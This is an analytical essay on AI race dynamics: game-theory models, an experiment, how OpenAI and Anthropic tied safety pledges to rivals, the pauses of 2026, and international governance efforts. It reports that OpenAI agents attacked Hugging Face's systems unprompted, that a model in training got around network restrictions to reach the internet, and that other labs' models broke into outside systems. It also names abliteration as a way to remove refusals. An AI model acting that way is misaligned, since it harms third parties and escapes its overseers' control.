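A company that comes second may still do well. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. Distillation is one way for an AI developer to do this. The competition may also have no end point, so that companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them were small, but they would also have repeated chances to reward or punish each other's behaviour.

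*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) directly models the size of the prize as W, the winner's advantage. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Suppose two equal countries each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both hold back. One of them could race and be sure to win unless there is a disaster, but racing carries a 15 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth an expected 0.85 to that country.

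If W is 1, the winner takes everything, so holding back is worth only 0.5 on average and the country races. If W is 0.1, holding back is worth 0.95 on average and the country has no reason to race. The danger is the same in both cases, but the country expects to lose less by coming second when W is 0.1.

Leaders' beliefs about the prize may therefore matter more than its true size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this point about companies whose leaders believe that the first to build AGI will decide humanity's fate. These companies may cut safety to win even if that belief is wrong.

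### Can talk of a race cause one?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which removes much of the benefit. People who want their country to race often describe a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which the rival will race whatever their country does. In the assurance game above, a rival can become more likely to race without any change in the payoffs. A keeps the rule if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will keep it, but breaks the rule if speeches about an unavoidable race lower that estimate to 40 percent. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about their own analysis, that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

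*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

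The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain. It was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

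Participants responded to their opponent's last move as one would expect if many people are willing to be careful as long as their rival is. But the researchers looked for this pattern after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm it. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas companies would share the harm from a disaster. Because participants reacted to what their opponents did, the experiment can't show whether talk about a race is enough to start one.

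## Have companies made their safety promises depend on rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made safety promises that depend on rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It now commits to delay only in situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. But in 2026 both companies also slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

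### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI says it must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

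The exception appears under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the world is already more dangerous, and OpenAI's own precautions prevent less harm than before. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that type of capability, on three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
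- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards prevent 100 cyberattacks a year when no other model can help the attackers. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 of the 100 attackers switch to it, so OpenAI's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks a year. OpenAI would have to decide whether removing them would cause a "meaningful" increase in attacks, and the framework gives no number for what counts as meaningful.

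The question could well come up first with an open-weight model, because people can easily strip its safeguards. OpenAI could very easily stay more protective than a model with no working safeguards, so the main limit on the company would be its own judgement of the overall risk.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if it does not invoke the exception. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes competitors' models. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise parts of it.

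Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the 2025 revision singled out the exception. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards above the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom. That works if only one company has such an exception, but if several do, a single careless developer could give all of them grounds to lower their requirements, even though each stayed a little safer than that developer.

### Anthropic's pledge before and after version 3.0

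Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It wrote then that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In a footnote, however, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

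Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, reversed the approach. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations in which its competitors' position or behaviour creates a commitment:

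| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
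| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of the three situations applies. In the assurance game, a company holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it might not be bound to hold back even if all of them were probably being careful.

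The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

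A model could therefore be dangerous in another way, such as by helping novices make biological weapons, without triggering either commitment. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger whatever its competitors do.

### Who has to prove what

In the new policy, Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

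The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still thought it better to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have said so. The old footnote is a partial answer to this, but it allowed dependence on rivals only as an exception, while the new policy makes it the rule for the costliest precautions.

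OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI starts with a requirement and may lower it only after confirming that a rival is careless. Anthropic makes no unilateral commitment to the strictest measures unless it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Without enough information about rivals, OpenAI must therefore keep its requirement, while Anthropic has no such commitment. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so this difference probably matters more than the exact wording of either policy. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, although OpenAI can rewrite it at any time.

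Anthropic did add some duties in version 3.0. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, have them reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Until July 2026 it also had to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the minimum is now 200 employees. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". These measures make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

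### Other developers, Seoul and the EU code

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that people could already get elsewhere might not count.

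The Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds a company's own risk thresholds has no exception for when rivals are careless, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exception or Anthropic's current policy. But either company could argue that its thresholds account for what competitors have already released.

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. At the end of that year METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of twenty that had signed by then. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories, was not on METR's list. However, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

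The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. When the European Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it. It said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, so it was objecting to the rules themselves rather than to what its competitors might do.

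### What OpenAI held back in 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's computers during a test without being asked to. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In response, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

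OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, which meant stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI raised its requirements and didn't invoke its exception for careless rivals. It says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

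Another incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

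It is less clear whether OpenAI strengthened its safety staff over the same period. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Pacing pledges and Anthropic's delay

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He also worried that AI was speeding up its own development. He proposed three steps and linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with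 authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei left joint limits on pace for later because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to his own for the whole industry. By the essay's date, 30 November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

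METR had already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is close to the doubling that would make a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, but that threshold covers progress in capabilities as a whole, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

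Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He argued that six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

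After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

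Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the company probably did move something, because Anthropic's prospectus for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

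Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about how much investors thought the delay would cost the company, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

Other critics think pauses of this length are much too short. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

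### Can rivalry improve safety?

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but the evidence is his own account.

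Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front to influence others by example, and that this pushes its rivals to go faster. If Anthropic's own precautions are inadequate, as he believes, its example spreads too low a standard while speeding up the race. Amodei acknowledges the tension but replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

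A practice also spreads more easily when it places little burden on a company. A company can publish a risk report or admit an evaluator and still release its next model on time. A long pause would delay the release, so rivals would copy one only if recruits cared a great deal about pauses.

### How much of the weakening did rivalry cause?

Rivalry is the best explanation for the change in Anthropic's pause pledge, because Anthropic gives it as the reason in the policy. But the company was responding to a danger it expected. It hadn't yet had to choose between pausing alone and falling behind careless competitors.

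Companies had also loosened some rules earlier for other reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model, because it judged that the dangers in question didn't require that protection.

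When OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals, it also stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the same framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle that risk through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

Competitors do not appear in any of these explanations. But cost is hard to separate from rivalry, because an extra month of testing costs a company more when a competitor is only a month behind.

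Doubts about measurement also explain part of the change. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so its older, more precise rules had become hard to apply. The same problem makes it hard to use promises that depend on rivals. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare across companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

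When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it also named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the factors behind the rewrite. OpenAI gave no political reason for its exception in its 2025 announcement. An anti-regulatory climate also makes rivalry matter more, because a company can't rely on the law to restrain its competitors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and calls for wider duties, including independent evaluation. A competitor can meet a duty to publish with a weak framework.

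The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the rivalry argument, which holds that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop alone. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work. It says that doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But these pauses lasted days or weeks, most followed embarrassing incidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Rivalry seems to deter companies less from pausing briefly after something has gone wrong than from promising in advance a pause that might last much longer.

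## Has cooperation between governments on safety standards declined?

Companies that worry about careless rivals would have less reason to if governments held every developer to the same safety rules. Governments have never agreed on such rules worldwide, but in 2023 and 2024 many agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophes and promised to work towards common standards. That cooperation weakened in 2025 and has partly recovered since the summer of 2026.

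How far cooperation has declined depends on what one measures. The table compares the main agreements by who took part, what they agreed to, whether the terms are binding and whether anyone checks compliance. It also includes the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which are law rather than a diplomatic agreement.

| Agreement | Who took part | What they agreed | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
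| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study the risks of frontier models together | No | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work towards shared risk thresholds | No | Nobody |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, including China, without the US and UK | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | No | Nobody |
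| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | To spread the benefits of AI | No | Nobody |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | Seven governments | To protect children online, including from AI-generated abuse images | No | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 193 countries | To meet again in May 2027 | No | Nobody; a panel reviews the science |
| APEC, July 2026 | 21 economies, including the US and China | To support open-source AI with "strong security assurance" | No | Nobody |
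| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 leaders, without the US and China | To seek mandatory testing and common standards | No | Nobody; it proposes a UN body |
| US-China talks, September to November 2026 | Two governments | To hold a dialogue and warn each other of incidents | No | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US and China | To build a common framework for evaluating models | No | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" |
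| EU high-risk duties, postponed in 2026 | 27 member states | To make providers manage risks and allow human oversight | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | National authorities |

No summit agreement was ever binding, so cooperation at the summits could hardly have declined in legal force or in checks on compliance. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no tests for frontier models. Apart from the EU's delay, any decline has to be in who takes part or what they promise.

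### Bletchley and Seoul

At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no rules for developers, but the summit led to a regular scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States also each set up a public institute to test models.

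Governments came closest to a common standard six months later in Seoul. Ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without extra precautions. They planned to discuss them before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the Seoul talks but didn't sign the ministers' statement, so participation had already slipped while Joe Biden was president.

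The Seoul summit also led to an international network of safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China.

### From Paris to New Delhi

Governments never set the shared thresholds. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), 61 countries and blocs signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration had about twice as many signatories as the one at Bletchley but contained much less about dangerous models.

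The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The United States objected to regulation itself. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

Both countries signed the next summit declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 others. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told the UN Security Council the previous September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and he repeated the message in New Delhi. The United States could still sign the declaration because it is voluntary and mostly about access to AI and economic growth.

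Earlier that month, the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the 2025 edition. About 30 other countries and organisations supported the new one. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so backing it would not have committed the United States to anything. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence of a political retreat than the US refusal in Paris, where even Britain found fault with the text.

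### What the new names changed

Three organisations dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, with a narrower remit that left out bias. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

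China Focus's essay, a runner-up in a student contest, argues that these changes were substantive because "safety" implies a danger that countries share and "security" an advantage that one country can have over another. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek fits that reading, since the commerce secretary presented it as a comparison with an adversary.

But the institutes kept testing models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The American government was therefore testing models from more companies than before CAISI was renamed, even as it took less interest in international rules.

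### Europe postpones its binding rules

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to manage their risks, check their training data for bias and make sure people can oversee the systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August, and the delay doesn't affect the separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

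Part of the reason is technical. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, but companies need to know which tests to run and what result is good enough. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to answer these questions, and a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. If the Act's duties had not been delayed, companies would have had to comply before knowing how regulators would judge them.

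Politics also played a part. The London think tank Chatham House attributes the EU's shift from safety towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. Delays in finishing standards can justify postponing a duty, but they don't explain why European leaders had started to describe regulation as a burden.

Chatham House adds that other countries haven't copied the EU's approach to AI as its supporters had hoped. The delay probably makes them less likely to do so, since a government can't learn much from rules that nobody has had to follow yet. The delay also leaves employers in Europe without these checks on hiring software for another year.

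### A busy summer with few commitments

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Évian in France in June 2026. France invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but their main commitments on AI concerned children. Their texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for developers to report how they manage risks, though officials had updated it only a month earlier.

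In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. A 40-member scientific panel presented a report on AI's risks and benefits, but its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The United States, which had opposed the panel's appointment, sent a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

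The UN's consultations before the Dialogue help explain why a global safety standard is hard to agree on. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no frontier developer may care more about access to AI than about how American and Chinese companies test it. The Dialogue's mandate also covers only one more session.

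APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, issued the summer statement most relevant to open-weight models. On 23 July its 21 members backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). China's industry minister, who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC ministerial statement on AI to secure cooperation on open source. The agreement between the United States and China is notable given the complaints in Washington about Chinese downloadable models. But the statement's phrase doesn't specify which tests a model would have to pass, so each government can interpret it as it likes.

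China and the United States were also building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories. Its growth gives governments another reason to align with one country or the other, but it doesn't prove that safety standards are splitting into two camps, because Pax Silica isn't a safety body.

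Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that this focus on two powers hides a good deal of agreement. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, APEC and the African Union, and found that the bodies increasingly shared priorities such as accountability and data protection. Their methods differ, however. On transparency, for instance, APEC relies on officials to approve a system's use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.

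Turbov argues that governments could accept each other's rules as equivalent if those rules achieve the same result. This is promising for everyday uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. It helps less with frontier models, because two governments that value accountability can still disagree about whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

### The attack that changed the mood

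Chatham House argues that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction becomes worse than coordination. Events in 2026 partly fit that prediction. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It mentions recent cases of AI systems getting out of control, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. It calls on developers to accept mandatory tests before release and on governments to coordinate their standards.

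The signatories also want UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passes agreed thresholds. This revives the idea of shared thresholds from Seoul and adds a body that could check compliance. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call creates no agency and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Most of the companies the signatories want to regulate are in the United States and China.

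### The United States and China start talking again

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The contact in 2026 therefore partly resumes this earlier dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September but did not reach a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House then announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

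Suppose a Chinese company discovered that one of its AI agents had broken into an American hospital's computers. A warning could help the hospital respond and stop American officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, but it would also reveal a weakness in a Chinese model. Unless the two governments agree in advance on what they must report, each will be tempted to stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

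In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Such an exchange would be closer to work on safety standards than the incident channel is, because governments that test models in similar ways can at least compare results.

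Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

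Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no mention of the agreement Bessent described in any written statement from the talks. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments are talking more than they did in 2025, but they haven't published a safety rule that either would have to follow.

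### The Paris Declaration

France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, to continue the discussions from Évian. The official text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

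Many news reports give six governments and ten companies instead. These figures match an earlier list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which described the list as still changing. That version includes the Japanese company Sakana AI but not Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the call, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The companies that signed include OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, but no Chinese developers.

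The text is more specific than most earlier ones. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use, which is a sensible response to the incidents of 2026. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

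The wording on open-weight models is weaker. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety, but they don't promise any specific action. The text names abliteration, a method that alters the weights to suppress a model's tendency to refuse.

The shutdown promise doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only operations the developer controls, not downloaded copies. Hugging Face's signature could matter more, but the declaration doesn't require it to remove modified models. The declaration also doesn't cover Alibaba, whose Qwen models people often modify.

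According to Stanciuc, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it has no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had at least planned to work out risk thresholds. Two and a half years later, a much smaller group made firmer promises about shutdowns and disclosure but still didn't say how much risk is too much. Britain hopes to advance international standards when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

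### Scientists kept working together

Technical cooperation held up much better than political agreement. The network of institutes ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025, and CAISI and the UK's AISI assessed Kimi K3 together in 2026. The Paris Declaration gives the network a possible role in making test results comparable between countries. Comparable results matter because governments can't enforce a common limit on dangerous capabilities until they can measure them in the same way.

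American and Chinese researchers also kept meeting. China Focus describes a privately funded dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that has held twelve rounds since 2019. The dialogue produced a shared glossary of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. Leading scientists from both countries also met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI shouldn't cross, such as copying itself without human approval. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of research priorities in Singapore.

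China Focus concludes that research cooperation intensified while political cooperation collapsed. Its examples show that research cooperation continued, but it doesn't compare the number of meetings or joint papers before and after 2025, so the claim of an increase is less certain. It also concedes that this research rarely reaches policymakers. For example, the glossary's definitions have no formal route into American standards, and Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague's position is independent of the state.

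### Was racing to blame?

Chatham House puts competition between the United States and China first among its explanations for the deadlock. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Both problems make a binding agreement unlikely. Inspections would reveal less about models that Chinese companies have already published, but they would still expose training methods and unreleased models.

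Rivalry explains less well why cooperation fell and then recovered. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and both countries still signed the declaration. It tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI. If rivalry alone determined how much the two countries cooperated, cooperation should have kept falling as the rivalry grew.

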